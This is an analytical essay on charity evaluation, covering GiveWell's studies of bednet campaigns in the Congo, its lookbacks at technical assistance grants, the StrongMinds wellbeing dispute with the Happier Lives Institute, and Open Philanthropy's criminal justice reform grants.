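GiveWell published a different version of the analysis in August, in *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*. It follows a method from an earlier study. *The impact of an insecticide treated bednet campaign on all-cause child mortality* (Dolan, BenYishay and colleagues, 2019) found that an earlier Congolese campaign cut the risk of death before age five by 41% in rural areas with more malaria, but had no detectable effect where there was less. GiveWell also looked only at rural areas with above-median malaria conditions. Children born there in the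 year after a campaign had a 16% (1.3 percentage point) lower risk of dying. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so this result is not statistically significant by itself, but a joint test of all the groups born after a campaign is significant (p = 0.021).

GiveWell's model predicts 28% fewer deaths from malaria in the first year. According to the footnote, malaria may cause up to half of all child deaths in these areas, so the model implies a fall of at most 14% in deaths from all causes. The new estimate of 16% is close to that maximum, but the earlier estimate of 27% is nearly double it. In the spring, GiveWell seems to have compared a measured fall in all deaths with a predicted fall in malaria deaths and taken the similar numbers as confirmation.

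The newer estimate is also too imprecise to test the model properly. Its interval includes anything from a slight increase in deaths to a fall of about a third, so it would have been compatible with half the predicted effect or double. There are a few other reasons for caution:

- Brownstone says he "kept running regressions", and GiveWell has publicly described several ways of making the comparison, including one between households on either side of a provincial border. If analysts choose between methods after seeing results, the one they prefer may look good partly by luck.
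- If clinics in a province improved at about the time the nets arrived, the analysis could credit the nets with the benefit.
- Mothers may misremember when a child was born or died, which would blur the comparison.
- The result applies to rural areas with a lot of malaria and gives little idea of what nets do in a city.

GiveWell hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis. In August, GiveWell was still reviewing the results and planned to submit the work for peer review. Many randomised trials elsewhere had already made it likely that nets save lives in the Congo, and for now the study adds modest evidence that they do.

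### Looking for what went wrong

GiveWell also paid a Congolese research organisation, Marakuja Kivu Research, to interview people in five provinces, from health officials to groups of mothers. It gave priority to places where campaigns had run into problems. The interviewers heard that people had twisted nets into ropes for log rafts, and that one family received extra nets because their daughter was dating the distributor. They also heard about a distributor who walked 40 kilometres into the forest to reach a religious group that rejects Western medicine but wanted nets.

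Brownstone said that with only these interviews, he would have written a much more negative report. That's to be expected when interviewers go looking for problems, so the stories they collect can't show how common the problems are. Hassenfeld found the interviews reassuring, because a partner who reports no problems isn't believable and the scale of misuse seemed to match what GiveWell had assumed. This is sensible up to a point, but if hearing of no problems is suspicious and hearing of many is normal, it isn't obvious what findings would have lowered his confidence. GiveWell does have a figure to test, at least for theft. Its page for the latest Congo grant, *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026), estimates that 8% of nets go missing before delivery. A random sample of households could check whether enough nets arrive, while interviews are better for finding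 out how the missing ones disappeared.

The most useful finding may have been how quickly nets wear out. Over 80% of babies slept under a net just after a campaign, but only about half did two years later and roughly 20% after three, according to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*. GiveWell had already assumed a steep decline. Now that the survey supports this assumption, the new grant includes up to $54 million for campaigns every 24 months in up to five provinces, if the government and other partners agree. The country has been aiming for every 30 months and has struggled to manage even that.

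### Technical assistance in Tanzania

The main obstacle to evaluating technical assistance grants is estimating what would have happened without them. Governments usually want this kind of help nationwide or in their worst-off regions, which leaves no obvious control group.

In 2025 GiveWell reviewed five technical assistance programmes that had received about $45 million. GiveWell (2026) concluded, without much confidence, that they had broadly met their goals and that it would probably fund them again.

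One of the grants was in Tanzania, where Results for Development, a US non-profit, helped the government supply amoxicillin tablets for children with pneumonia. The share of health facilities with the tablets in stock rose from 48% to 90% between 2017 and 2022, according to GiveWell. To estimate how much of this would have happened anyway, GiveWell paid for surveyors to check the supply of medicines that the grant did not target. If the supply of those medicines had improved just as much, a general improvement in Tanzania's health system could explain the whole increase for amoxicillin.

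GiveWell's accounts of these other medicines don't fully agree. Adam Salisbury, who led the review, said at the webinar that supplies of paracetamol, benzylpenicillin, and zinc with rehydration salts had generally risen, but more slowly than supplies of amoxicillin. The written review says that packs of zinc and rehydration salts became harder to find. This difference could greatly change the estimate of the grant's effect. Amoxicillin rose by 42 points, so the estimate would be about 22 points if the comparison medicines rose by 20, and 52 if they fell by 10.

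The comparison may also be biased, in either direction. Clinics can stock zinc and rehydration salts in other forms, so the government may not have tried as hard to replace the packs when an outside supply contract ended, which would make the grant look better than it was. But a Tanzanian official told GiveWell that Results for Development had helped the ministry forecast demand for other medicines too. If the comparison medicines benefited from this, the grant would look worse than it was.

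The grant also paid for some of the amoxicillin, at the start and again during the pandemic, so part of the increase was medicine that GiveWell had bought. Perhaps the best sign that the grant helped is that supply was still at around 80% to 90% after the government had begun, by 2024, to obtain all of the tablets through its own budget or other donors it had found. Officials also said the help had mattered because the old forecasts had been too low, which had led the ministry to buy too little. But this doesn't show how long the ministry would have taken to fix the forecasts without help.

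### India and Liberia

Evidence Action helps Indian states run school deworming days by training teachers, watching for contracts that are about to expire and following up on missing pills. According to government data from five states, coverage rose from about 55% before this help began to about 80% three years later. GiveWell calculates that the grants would be worth 25x if Evidence Action caused the whole increase. Its best guess is 8x, which implies it credits Evidence Action with very roughly a third of the increase.

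That third is a judgement, since nobody knows what the states would have done on their own. Evidence Action chose states with low coverage and many infections, where the government might soon have increased its efforts anyway. GiveWell never paid for an independent survey before the work began, and the results of later independent surveys often differed from the government's figures. The lookback also kept the same assumption about how much deworming raises adult income, so it did not help settle the dispute about the Kenyan trial.

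For a similar programme that gives Indian schoolchildren iron and folic acid, there was a baseline survey, but it made the picture more confusing:

| Share of children getting the full dose | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Action's surveys, assisted states | 28% | 61% | about 34 points |
| Government data, assisted states | 57% | 74% | 17 points |
| Government data, other states | 43% | 62% | 19 points |

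The government's data suggests that Evidence Action's help made no difference. GiveWell counts this against the grant but gives it little weight, because people who know the data well think it is poor, and some past figures changed between downloads. Two GiveWell teams reviewed the same grant and rated it at 8x and 19x. They used different assumptions about anaemia and also disagreed about how much the grant had improved coverage. A funder with an 8x bar would consider the grant marginal at the lower rating and excellent at the higher one.

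In Liberia, Evidence Action helped the government introduce a combined test for HIV and syphilis. The number of pregnant women tested for syphilis rose from about 50,000 in 2021 to 190,000 in 2024, slightly more than GiveWell had predicted. There is less evidence on treatment, which is what matters for their babies. Surveyors found only 14 usable patient records in 2022 and 40 in 2023. By 2024 they had 101, and these suggested that about 90% of women with syphilis got the right drug, compared with the 52% GiveWell had expected. GiveWell thinks 90% is surprisingly high. Clinics that keep good records may also be better at treating people, which would inflate the figure.

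GiveWell's new estimates for all five programmes show how much the counterfactual matters. The last column gives GiveWell's 25th to 75th percentile range.

| Programme | Original estimate | New best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deworming, India | none | 8x | 2x to 16x |
| Iron and folic acid, India | 12x | 8x | 3x to 15x |
| Amoxicillin, Tanzania | 5x | 9x | 2x to 13x |
| Syphilis tests, Liberia | 14x | 12x | 3x to 18x |
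| Malaria vaccine, Ghana, Kenya and Malawi | 12x | 14x | 12x to 16x |

These ranges reflect only uncertainty about what would have happened without the grants, not about how well the treatments work. The malaria vaccine's range is narrow because GiveWell is confident that the grant brought the vaccine to parts of the three countries a year earlier. For the other four grants, even the middle half of the possibilities runs from well below the bar to well above it, so "we would make this grant again" is a weak conclusion.

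GiveWell plans to pay for more baseline and independent surveys and to write down in advance what coverage it expects. It also wants to spend less time on detailed models of these grants and more on finding out whether governments trust the organisation it is funding. That seems reasonable given how often the programmes changed, though trust is harder for outsiders to check than a number in a spreadsheet.

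### An election and a pandemic

When a grant goes badly, GiveWell asks whether it could reasonably have predicted the problem, which Salisbury compares to a post-mortem. In Tanzania, for example, COVID-19 used up government money that would have paid for amoxicillin. GiveWell let Results for Development spend some of its advice budget on the drug and later added about $1 million. Salisbury thinks the shortfall would have been hard to predict.

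The presidential election of August 2022 delayed the malaria vaccine in Kenya. GiveWell calls this delay easily foreseeable and treats it as a mistake, even though vaccination began only two months late. It says the same about Liberia, where its grant was due to end a year before the next funding round of the Global Fund, which pays for many of the tests. GiveWell also hadn't noticed that the budget there left out inflation. Along with pandemic delays, these problems led to an extra $1.2 million.

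The distinction is useful because the two kinds of failure call for different changes. Someone planning a vaccine launch can look up the date of an election. Nobody in 2018 could have scheduled around COVID-19, but a funder with many grants can expect something to disrupt a few of them. Three of the five technical assistance programmes needed more time or money than planned, and GiveWell now intends to allow for this in its budgets.

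Deciding afterwards what was foreseeable is risky because almost anything looks more predictable once it has happened. Writing a short list of likely disruptions before the grant would make the judgement fairer. Evaluators should also ask whether good luck, such as the fall of the naira, was foreseeable.

### When to look back, and at which grants

Julie Faller of GiveWell says the timing of a review should depend on when the grant's benefits were expected. If a charity hands out nets or vaccines, most of the benefit comes while the grant is running, so GiveWell can review it soon afterwards. A grant meant to change what a government does needs longer, because GiveWell has to see whether officials continue the work after the help stops. But data become harder to find over time, and an early review can stop GiveWell from repeating a mistake in its next grants.

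GiveWell looked at the technical assistance grants while four of the five programmes were still running, so it could not yet see what happens when the outside experts leave. It also spent only one to two weeks on each, choosing to cover more programmes in less depth.

The choice of grants to review affects what we can learn from the results. GiveWell picked its grants to New Incentives and Helen Keller because enough time had passed, the grants were large or otherwise important, and the findings could help with upcoming decisions. These criteria are useful for improving future grants, but they make the results a poor guide to GiveWell's overall record, since a small failed grant that nobody wants to renew is less likely to be reviewed. The technical assistance grants were the first five GiveWell had made, which left less room to choose favourable cases, but some of them date from when GiveWell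 had only seven full-time researchers.

With so few reviews, a single grant can determine whether GiveWell's predictions look too high or too low overall. GiveWell expected the New Incentives and Helen Keller grants to avert 6,500 deaths together, and it now estimates 8,350. The new total is more than a quarter higher, even though one of the two predictions was nearly five times too high. If GiveWell had reviewed only the Helen Keller and dispenser grants, it would have looked consistently overoptimistic. To find out how good its predictions usually are, it could choose some grants for review at random, and ideally announce which ones before anyone knows the results.

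## StrongMinds and the measurement of wellbeing

Two different evaluators estimated the value of the same programme run by StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression. They used many of the same studies, but one estimate was more than four times the other.

StrongMinds offers group talking therapy, mainly in Uganda and Zambia. Groups of five to ten people meet for 90 minutes a week to find more social support and deal with the relationships that make their depression worse. Community members with a few weeks' training lead the sessions, which keeps the cost low. The course lasts six weeks, down from 12.

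In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute estimated that StrongMinds was about ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers. In March 2023 GiveWell published its own estimate of 2.3 times. It thought StrongMinds did about 25% as much good per dollar as the grants it was then making at the margin, though anything from 5% to 80% seemed possible.

### WELLBYs and the successive estimates

The institute measures benefits in wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point increase on a scale from 0 to 10, lasting one year for one person. The scale usually measures how satisfied people say they are with their lives. Someone who goes from 4 to 5 and stays there for two years gains two WELLBYs.

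GiveWell used the same unit in its assessment, so the estimates are easy to compare. The benefit per person includes effects on the rest of the household.

| Date | Evaluator | WELLBYs per person treated | WELLBYs per $1,000 | Compared with cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Happier Lives Institute | – | – | 12x (4x to 24x) |
| 2022 | Happier Lives Institute | 13.2 | 77 | about 10x |
| March 2023 | GiveWell | 1.8 | 17 (3 to 57) | 2.3x (0.4x to 7.5x) |
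| March 2023 | Happier Lives Institute | 10.5 | 62 | about 8x |
| November 2023 | Happier Lives Institute | 2.2 | 30 | about 4x |
| November 2024 | Happier Lives Institute | 1.8 | 40 | 5.3x |
| November 2026 | Happier Lives Institute | 1.8 | 40 | 5.3x |

The last column compares StrongMinds' effect on wellbeing with that of GiveDirectly's cash, so its multiples are not on the same scale as GiveWell's funding bar.

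The two sides now agree almost exactly on the benefit per person. *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (McGuire, Dupret and colleagues, 2024) estimates it at 1.80 WELLBYs, and GiveWell estimated 1.8 the year before. Their cost-effectiveness estimates still differ, at 40 and 17 WELLBYs per $1,000 respectively, because the newer report puts the cost of treating someone at $45 and GiveWell put it at $105.

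Falling costs also make the Happier Lives Institute's revision look smaller. Its estimate of the benefit per person fell by 86% between 2022 and 2024, but its estimate per $1,000 fell by only about half, because the cost per person had dropped from $170. If therapy still cost that much, the 2024 estimate of 1.8 WELLBYs per person would make StrongMinds only about 1.4 times as good as cash. In a note added to its *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023), the institute predicted that the next update would lower the estimate by about 25% or more, and it fell by about half.

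### Where the gap came from

GiveWell's assessment lists the inputs on both sides, which makes it possible to see how much each one contributed to the original gap.

| Input | Institute, 2022 | GiveWell, 2023 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial effect, in standard deviations | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Share left after GiveWell's extra discounts for bias and scale | 100% | 51% | 2.0 |
| Multiplier for how long the effect lasts | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
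| Multiplier for the rest of the household | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Life satisfaction points per standard deviation | 2.17 | 1.56 | 1.4 |
| **WELLBYs per person treated** | **13.2** | **1.8** | **7.3** |
| Cost per person | $170 | $105 | 1.6 |
| **WELLBYs per $1,000** | **77** | **17** | **4.5** |

No single input differs by much more than a factor of two, but the differences multiply to about 7.4 (2.0 × 1.2 × 2.2 × 1.4). GiveWell's lower cost figure narrows the gap to a factor of 4.5.

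Leaving aside household effects, GiveWell made six cuts of between 10% and 25%, which together leave only 29% of the benefit (0.8 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8). GiveWell called these adjustments subjective and said it had little evidence to constrain them. It may also have counted the same doubt twice. It cut the size of the effect because programmes tend to get worse as they grow, and it gave the same problem as one reason to cut the duration.

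GiveWell reduced its estimate of the therapy's effect size by 20% because people who have spent weeks in a therapy group may say they feel better whether or not they do. The Happier Lives Institute replies that the available evidence suggests this isn't a major problem, and that it would affect all research based on self-reports. In the experiments it relied on, surveyors told people which answer they expected, and this made little difference to the responses. GiveWell doubts that we can learn much from this about beliefs people formed during therapy. The institute's point about self-reports is a good one when comparing therapy with cash, since people report the benefits of both, but it doesn't help much in a comparison with mosquito nets, because malaria deaths aren't measured by self-report.

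Journals are also more likely to publish trials with impressive results. The Happier Lives Institute had discounted its estimate of therapy's benefit by about 10% for this, and GiveWell took off another 15%. After a full review of the literature in November 2023, the institute raised its discount to 36%, more than both cuts combined. Its August 2024 update lowered its estimate of the average benefit to the person treated from 2.6 to 1.9 WELLBYs, partly as a result of checking the trials for bias.

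GiveWell made the remaining 25% cut to account for therapy being delivered less well outside trials. Larger trials had tended to find smaller effects, and one trial of the same kind of therapy, which followed a rapid expansion, found no effect.

The Happier Lives Institute estimated that the benefits of StrongMinds' therapy last for up to five years, shrinking over time. GiveWell doubted that four to eight weeks of sessions would help for so long, and it knew of no study that had followed people in a low-income country for more than 15 months after this kind of group therapy. But there was evidence that some other therapies led by lay people had lasting benefits, so GiveWell cut the estimated duration by only 20%.

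The biggest source of disagreement was how much family members benefit. If a mother recovers from depression, her children and husband probably feel better too, and even a small benefit to each of them adds up. The institute assumed that the household has 4.85 other people and that each gains 53% as much as the person treated, so the total is 1 + 4.85 × 0.53, or about 3.6 times the direct benefit. GiveWell used 4.3 people and 15%, which gives about 1.6 times.

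The 53% came from three studies. In two, the people treated were caring for seriously ill children, who probably depend on their carers more than a StrongMinds client's relatives typically depend on the client. In the third, the people treated were children who had been in road accidents. A blogger noticed that parents in the accident study had become more depressed, not less, and correcting this lowered the 53% to 38%. By November 2023 the institute was using 16%. GiveWell had very little evidence for its 15%, so the close match is partly luck, but GiveWell was right to be sceptical of the original figure.

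**From depression to life satisfaction.** Most therapy trials measure depression, so both sides had to convert the results to life satisfaction. The institute assumes that a one standard deviation improvement in depression equals a one standard deviation improvement in life satisfaction. GiveWell cut this by 10%, since someone with no symptoms of depression isn't necessarily satisfied with life. It took off another 20% because people selected for depression probably vary less in life satisfaction than everyone else, so a standard deviation is worth fewer points. The institute still uses a one-to-one conversion. Researchers could largely resolve this disagreement by asking about life satisfaction in the next trial.

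### The trial in Kampala

In 2023 both sides were waiting for results from a trial that might answer several of these questions. *Therapy, Mental Health, and Human Capital Accumulation among Adolescents in Uganda* (Baird, Ozler and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,919 girls aged 13 to 19 who were at risk of moderate or severe depression. The girls lived near 106 youth clubs that BRAC, a large development charity, ran in and around Kampala. The researchers randomly assigned the clubs to group therapy, group therapy followed by $69 in cash, or neither. Young club mentors, trained and supervised by StrongMinds, led 14 weekly sessions in late 2019.

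A year later, 18% of the control group had minimal depression, and the share was 5 percentage points higher in the therapy group. After two years the difference had disappeared. Therapy had no clear effect on moderate or severe depression at any point. Adding cash made the girls' mental health worse, perhaps because they had hoped to start a business with the money but the pandemic forced them to spend it on food for their families. Baird and colleagues estimate that the therapy cost about eight times Uganda's GDP per person for each year of healthy life gained, and conclude that its effects were too small for it to be cost-effective.

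The Happier Lives Institute gives the Kampala trial 20% of the weight in its estimate, and divides the rest between 84 other trials of therapy in poorer countries and StrongMinds' own monitoring data. If the Kampala trial had all the weight, the estimate for StrongMinds would be 6.95 WELLBYs per $1,000, slightly less than the 7.55 for cash. The institute's *Baird et al. and StrongMinds FAQ* argues that the trial differs too much from the current programme to count for more. It was StrongMinds' first attempt to treat adolescents, to use young facilitators and to work through a partner. The facilitators had little experience, 44% of the girls never attended, and the pandemic overlapped with the later surveys. The institute adds that the trial would get only about 3% of the weight if it were no more relevant than any of the other 84.

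Of these objections, the girls' age and the mentors' inexperience are more plausible explanations than low attendance or the pandemic. In StrongMinds' own programmes, only 4% of clients miss every session. Assuming that girls who stayed away gained nothing, the average effect would have been about 1.8 times as large if attendance in the trial had been that high. That would raise the better of the two main results immediately after therapy from a little over 0.15 standard deviations to just under 0.3, still far below the 0.8 that both evaluators started from in 2023. The pandemic can't explain that result, because the researchers did the survey between November 2019 and February 2020.

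The objection about working through a partner has become weaker. In December 2025 the Happier Lives Institute reported that StrongMinds no longer provides therapy directly and relies on former clients, teachers, government health workers and other charities. But StrongMinds has had years to learn how to do this, and after the trial it replaced young mentors with teachers in its work with adolescents and increased training.

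The exact weight given to the Kampala trial has little effect on whether StrongMinds beats cash. If the trial alone implies 7 WELLBYs per $1,000 and has a weight of 20%, the other evidence must imply about 49 to give a combined estimate of 40. With half the weight on the trial, StrongMinds would still produce 28 WELLBYs per $1,000, or 3.7 times as many as cash. It would fall below cash only if the trial had nearly all the weight. But this result depends on the other evidence being sound. If most of the 84 trials share a bias towards positive self-reports, averaging more of them won't remove it. No Lean Season also looked good in its early trials, but a much larger one found almost no effect.

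GiveWell has made less public use of the trial. In 2023 it said it would prioritize reviewing the trial if it did more work on StrongMinds, but GiveWell (2025) still refers to the 2023 conclusion.

StrongMinds is raising money for a randomised trial of its current programme, which would be a better test, and has been running a pilot. The institute says it would seriously reconsider its recommendation if the effects are as small as in Kampala. The trial is rather late. *StrongMinds should not be a top-rated charity (yet)* pointed out that in 2017 the charity had promised regular follow-ups and a rigorous outside trial. By mid-2025 StrongMinds had treated over 1.1 million people. Its *Evidence* page lists a 2025 trial with 328 participants, but that trial compared six weeks of therapy with eight, so it can't show how either compares with no therapy.

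The Happier Lives Institute lists StrongMinds as a Top Charity for 2026. It has paused its recommendation of Friendship Bench, a therapy charity in Zimbabwe that had the same status, and said it would announce a decision by the end of November 2026. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, decided not to rely on the institute yet and continues to rely on GiveWell, according to its report *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*.

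### What cheaper therapy would change

GiveWell said in 2023 that StrongMinds was less cost-effective than its marginal grants even on optimistic assumptions, but that may no longer be true. In 2024, StrongMinds spent $9.8 million treating about 427,000 people, or $23 each. If each person still gains the 1.8 WELLBYs GiveWell estimated, that is 78 WELLBYs per $1,000. GiveWell put its marginal grants at 70 WELLBYs per $1,000 when its bar was 10x, so a 6x bar would be equivalent to roughly 42.

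This calculation is probably too generous to StrongMinds. It leaves out the Kampala trial, and the $23 covers only StrongMinds' own spending, so it may omit contributions from governments and other charities. Therapy may also have become less effective as it became cheaper. Still, the fall in cost from $105 to $23 is larger than most of the disagreements about effects, which seems a good reason for GiveWell to look again.

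### Comparing therapy with saving a life

Therapy and cash both improve people's lives. To compare therapy with mosquito nets, which save lives, an evaluator also has to decide how much good preventing a death does.

GiveWell compares different outcomes by giving each a value, called a moral weight. Doubling someone's consumption for a year is worth 1 unit, preventing the loss of a year of healthy life to disability is worth 2.3, and preventing the death of a five-year-old is worth 134. On a standard health scale, a year of mild depression counts as losing 0.145 of a healthy year, so preventing it is worth about a third of a unit. Preventing the five-year-old's death is therefore worth about as much as preventing 400 years of mild depression.

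These weights were mainly based on the views of GiveWell's staff until 2019, when a child's death counted for 48 and an adult's for 85. GiveWell then paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, and raised both weights to 100. According to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, many people in Ghana and Kenya refused to choose cash over saving a life, no matter how many people would receive the cash, so GiveWell had to use its own judgement to turn the answers into a number. It later adjusted the weights by age after asking about 70 of its largest donors.

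The Happier Lives Institute's best argument is that people's reports about their own lives are a better guide than a set of weights that GiveWell itself finds unsatisfactory. The institute says in *How we vet charities* that self-reports show what affects people as they live their lives, not just what they or evaluators expect to matter. GiveWell accepts much of this and sees WELLBYs as a useful independent check. But a child who dies of malaria can't report the loss on a scale from 0 to 10, so evaluators who use WELLBYs still have to decide how much weight to give that death.

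One way to value a death is by the wellbeing the person would otherwise have had:

value of preventing a death = (average life satisfaction − neutral point) × years of life gained

The neutral point is the score at which being alive is neither better nor worse than being dead. For its 2022 figures, the institute assumed an average life satisfaction of 4.95, 50 more years of life and a cost of $3,000 per death averted. It also added 6.4 WELLBYs per $1,000 for less grief and higher incomes. It gave results for a range of neutral points without choosing one, while GiveWell used 0.5.

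| Neutral point | Nets, WELLBYs per $1,000 | Better than StrongMinds at 40? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | yes |
| 0.5 | 81 | yes |
| 2 | 56 | yes |
| 4 | 22 | no |

On these figures, StrongMinds overtakes nets once the neutral point reaches about 2.9. On GiveWell's estimate of 17 WELLBYs per $1,000, the neutral point would have to reach about 4.3. Someone who thinks death is not bad for the person who dies would count only the 6.4 and prefer therapy on either estimate.

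GiveWell also argued that the institute's 2022 results were hard to believe, because they implied that treating 19 people was as valuable as preventing a young child's death, and that therapy was worth more to someone than $1,000 in cash. The institute can reply that the reason to ask people about their lives is to test such intuitions, and GiveWell admitted that people may not know what would make them best off. But the institute's later estimates have mostly removed the conflict. It would now take about 140 treatments, at 1.8 WELLBYs each, to match the value of preventing that death, and the institute values a $1,000 transfer at 9.2 WELLBYs, more than one treatment. It still ranks therapy above cash because therapy costs so much less.

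### What more data could settle

Most of the gap in 2023 came from disagreements about facts. When GiveWell replaced WELLBYs with its own moral weights, its estimate of StrongMinds fell from about 25% to about 20% as good as GiveWell's marginal grants, a small change compared with the 7.3-fold difference in the estimated benefit per person. A trial that followed clients and their families for several years could settle much of the remaining disagreement. It would need to measure life satisfaction as well as depression, and record household size. It is harder to check whether people answer honestly, though using surveyors with no visible connection to the therapy would help.

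Even a perfect trial of StrongMinds would leave donors disagreeing about whether to fund nets or therapy. Suppose it confirmed that StrongMinds produces 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, and everyone accepted the figures for nets. A donor with a neutral point of 0.5 should still choose nets, while one with a neutral point of 4 should choose therapy. A survey could show where people in Uganda would put the neutral point, but it couldn't settle whether donors should adopt their answer or whether life satisfaction is all that matters. GiveWell staff say in *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* that "more work won't resolve what are ultimately ethical judgments". GiveWell offers a spreadsheet in which donors can enter their own moral weights and see how its top charities compare.

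## Criminal justice grants and written reasoning

GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute both published their inputs, so anyone could see why their estimates of StrongMinds differed. Outsiders had much less information when they tried to judge Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform in the United States. These grants were also part of a style of giving in which failure is normal.

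### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained this style in *Hits-based giving* (2016). He judged grants by the good they do on average, so a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths was as promising to him as preventing 500 for certain. He was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, and suspected that a few enormous successes account for most of the good that philanthropy does. He cited the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crops, which helped start the Green Revolution, but acknowledged that survivorship bias may make such stories look more typical than they are.

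If most grants fail even when the funder is good, a single failure is very weak evidence about the funder's quality. For example, a good funder's grants might each have a 10% chance of succeeding, while a poor funder's have a 5% chance and so do half as much good on average.

| Grants so far | Chance that the good funder has no hits | Chance that the poor funder has no hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
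| 20 | 12% | 36% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% |

The poor funder is only about three times as likely as the good one to have twenty failures in a row. An observer would need to see nearly 200 grants to have an 80% chance of identifying the poor funder, with only a 5% chance of mistaking the good one for a poor one.

Even that assumes that the grants succeed or fail independently and that someone counts the successes. Open Philanthropy made hundreds of criminal justice grants, but they depended on the same political climate and largely on one person's judgement, so they could easily have failed together. Wildeford's *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (December 2016) proposed a study to count the successes, and Wildeford offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

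Karnofsky concluded that staff should not require strong evidence or expert agreement, and should not expect to justify every grant fully in writing, since the best ideas may be hard to explain to outsiders. A funder with terrible judgement could say the same, but he replied that good hits-based givers admit their doubts and study the best arguments against their ideas. Open Philanthropy would also try to publish enough for readers to see the main pros and cons, the key premises, and what they could do to reach a confident view of their own.

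### Reasoning transparency

In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a guide to explaining reasoning well in writing. He wanted readers of an analysis to be able to answer the question "How should I update my view in response to this?" He mainly advised writers to open with a summary that links each point to the fuller argument, say which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it.

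Support for a claim can be anything from careful study of several trials to a vague impression or a source the author can't remember. Muehlhauser lets authors make claims without good support, as long as they don't imply that they have it. He praises phrases like "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", which rarely appear in scientific papers. In one report he gave rough costs for some sleep research and warned that they came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten. In a report on consciousness, he told readers not to treat his four main assumptions as findings, because he had held them before he began.

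Here is an invented sentence of the kind he wanted people to stop writing:

> The evidence suggests that bail reform in this county is a promising opportunity.

Written to his standard, it might become:

> We recommend $80,000 for a campaign to end cash bail for minor charges, mainly because the new prosecutor has promised to support it. We think there is a 20% chance (range 5% to 40%) that the campaign succeeds because of our grant, in which case the jail would hold about 100 fewer people for five years. The 100 comes from the jail's published records, which we checked. The 20% is a guess based on talking to four local organisers, who all want us to make the grant. We have only skimmed the research on whether bail reform affects crime.

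The new version is much longer and makes the grant sound less impressive. But a sceptical reader now knows to ask the prosecutor and to distrust the 20%, and could check nothing in the original.

### The criminal justice programme

Open Philanthropy began as part of GiveWell, whose early page *Criminal Justice Reform* gives two reasons for the first grants. Staff had found people promoting an appealing view that seemed underfunded, and more than twenty states had recently passed reforms. In 2015 the organisation hired Chloe Cockburn to lead the work. GiveWell's *The process of hiring our first cause-specific Program Officer* calls the hire higher-stakes than any single grant the organisation had made, and says the organisation expected her to recommend at least $5 million a year. By 2017 her budget was about $25 million a year.

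Karnofsky wanted Cockburn to largely determine the strategy and the grants because she knew the most about the subject. Her views came from years of conversations, many of which she couldn't share, so Open Philanthropy explained why it trusted her instead of trying to document everything she knew.

It did use a rough calculation where it could. Staff valued averting a year in prison at $50,000 and a year in jail at $100,000, then divided the total by 100 because they wanted at least a hundredfold return. After discounts for uncertainty and for other people's share of the credit, the result had to exceed the size of the grant. In the invented bail campaign, having 100 fewer people in jail for five years averts 500 jail-years, or 100 after allowing for the 20% chance. Those are worth $10 million, and dividing by 100 gives a limit of $100,000, so the $80,000 grant passes. If the chance is actually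 10%, the limit falls to $50,000 and the grant fails.

Open Philanthropy's early funding bar was a hundredfold return (100x), roughly what it thought cash transfers to very poor people achieved. In July 2019, it announced in *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* that the best global health charities set a much higher standard, about 1,000x. The following year, Cockburn said in an interview that, with a lot of guessing, the criminal justice grants came out at around 250x, which was above the old bar but far below the new one.

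Cockburn thought the true figure was closer to 1,000x. One of her reasons was that keeping a jail bed empty for a year might be worth $250,000. For a grant that only affected jails, using that value would by itself raise 250x to 625x.

Open Philanthropy left criminal justice reform in November 2021. Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained that Cockburn and her colleague Jesse Rothman would continue their work at a new organisation, Just Impact, with about $50 million from Open Philanthropy over three and a half years. Robinson and Berger said the main reason for the change was that global health work was more cost-effective. They also praised the team for influencing the field, attracting other donors and contributing to "some notable wins", which they did not list.

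The whole programme seems to have cost between $180 million and $200 million, depending on what one counts. Robinson and Berger say it had made over $130 million in grants in six years, and Open Philanthropy now puts the exit grant at $52 million, which makes at least $182 million. Sempere (2022), in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, used the grants database to count $199.6 million from 2013 to 2021. He noticed that the funder's website listed $138.8 million, but thought that figure was probably out of date.

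### Sempere's estimates

Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, thought the grants had probably been a poor use of money and that Open Philanthropy could have realised this sooner. He modelled a nationwide campaign that would cost $2 billion to $20 billion and have a 1% to 10% chance of cutting the prison population by 25% to 75%. If it succeeded, the reform would come 5 to 50 years sooner than otherwise. He assumed that a prisoner loses the equivalent of 0.2 to 6 years of healthy life for each year in prison. A loss of more than one year would mean that prison is worse than being dead. He made similar models of a campaign to close Rikers Island, a New York jail, and of two of GiveWell's best-known charities.

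| | Cost per year of healthy life, 90% interval | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|
| Nationwide reform | $1,300 to $290,000 | $8,160 |
| Closing Rikers | $200 to $19,000 | $837 |
| GiveDirectly | $160 to $2,700 | $690 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | $90 to $800 | $245 |

Sempere was most impressed that the intervals for nationwide reform and for malaria nets don't overlap. Both estimates are extremely uncertain, but the estimate for nets is still better.

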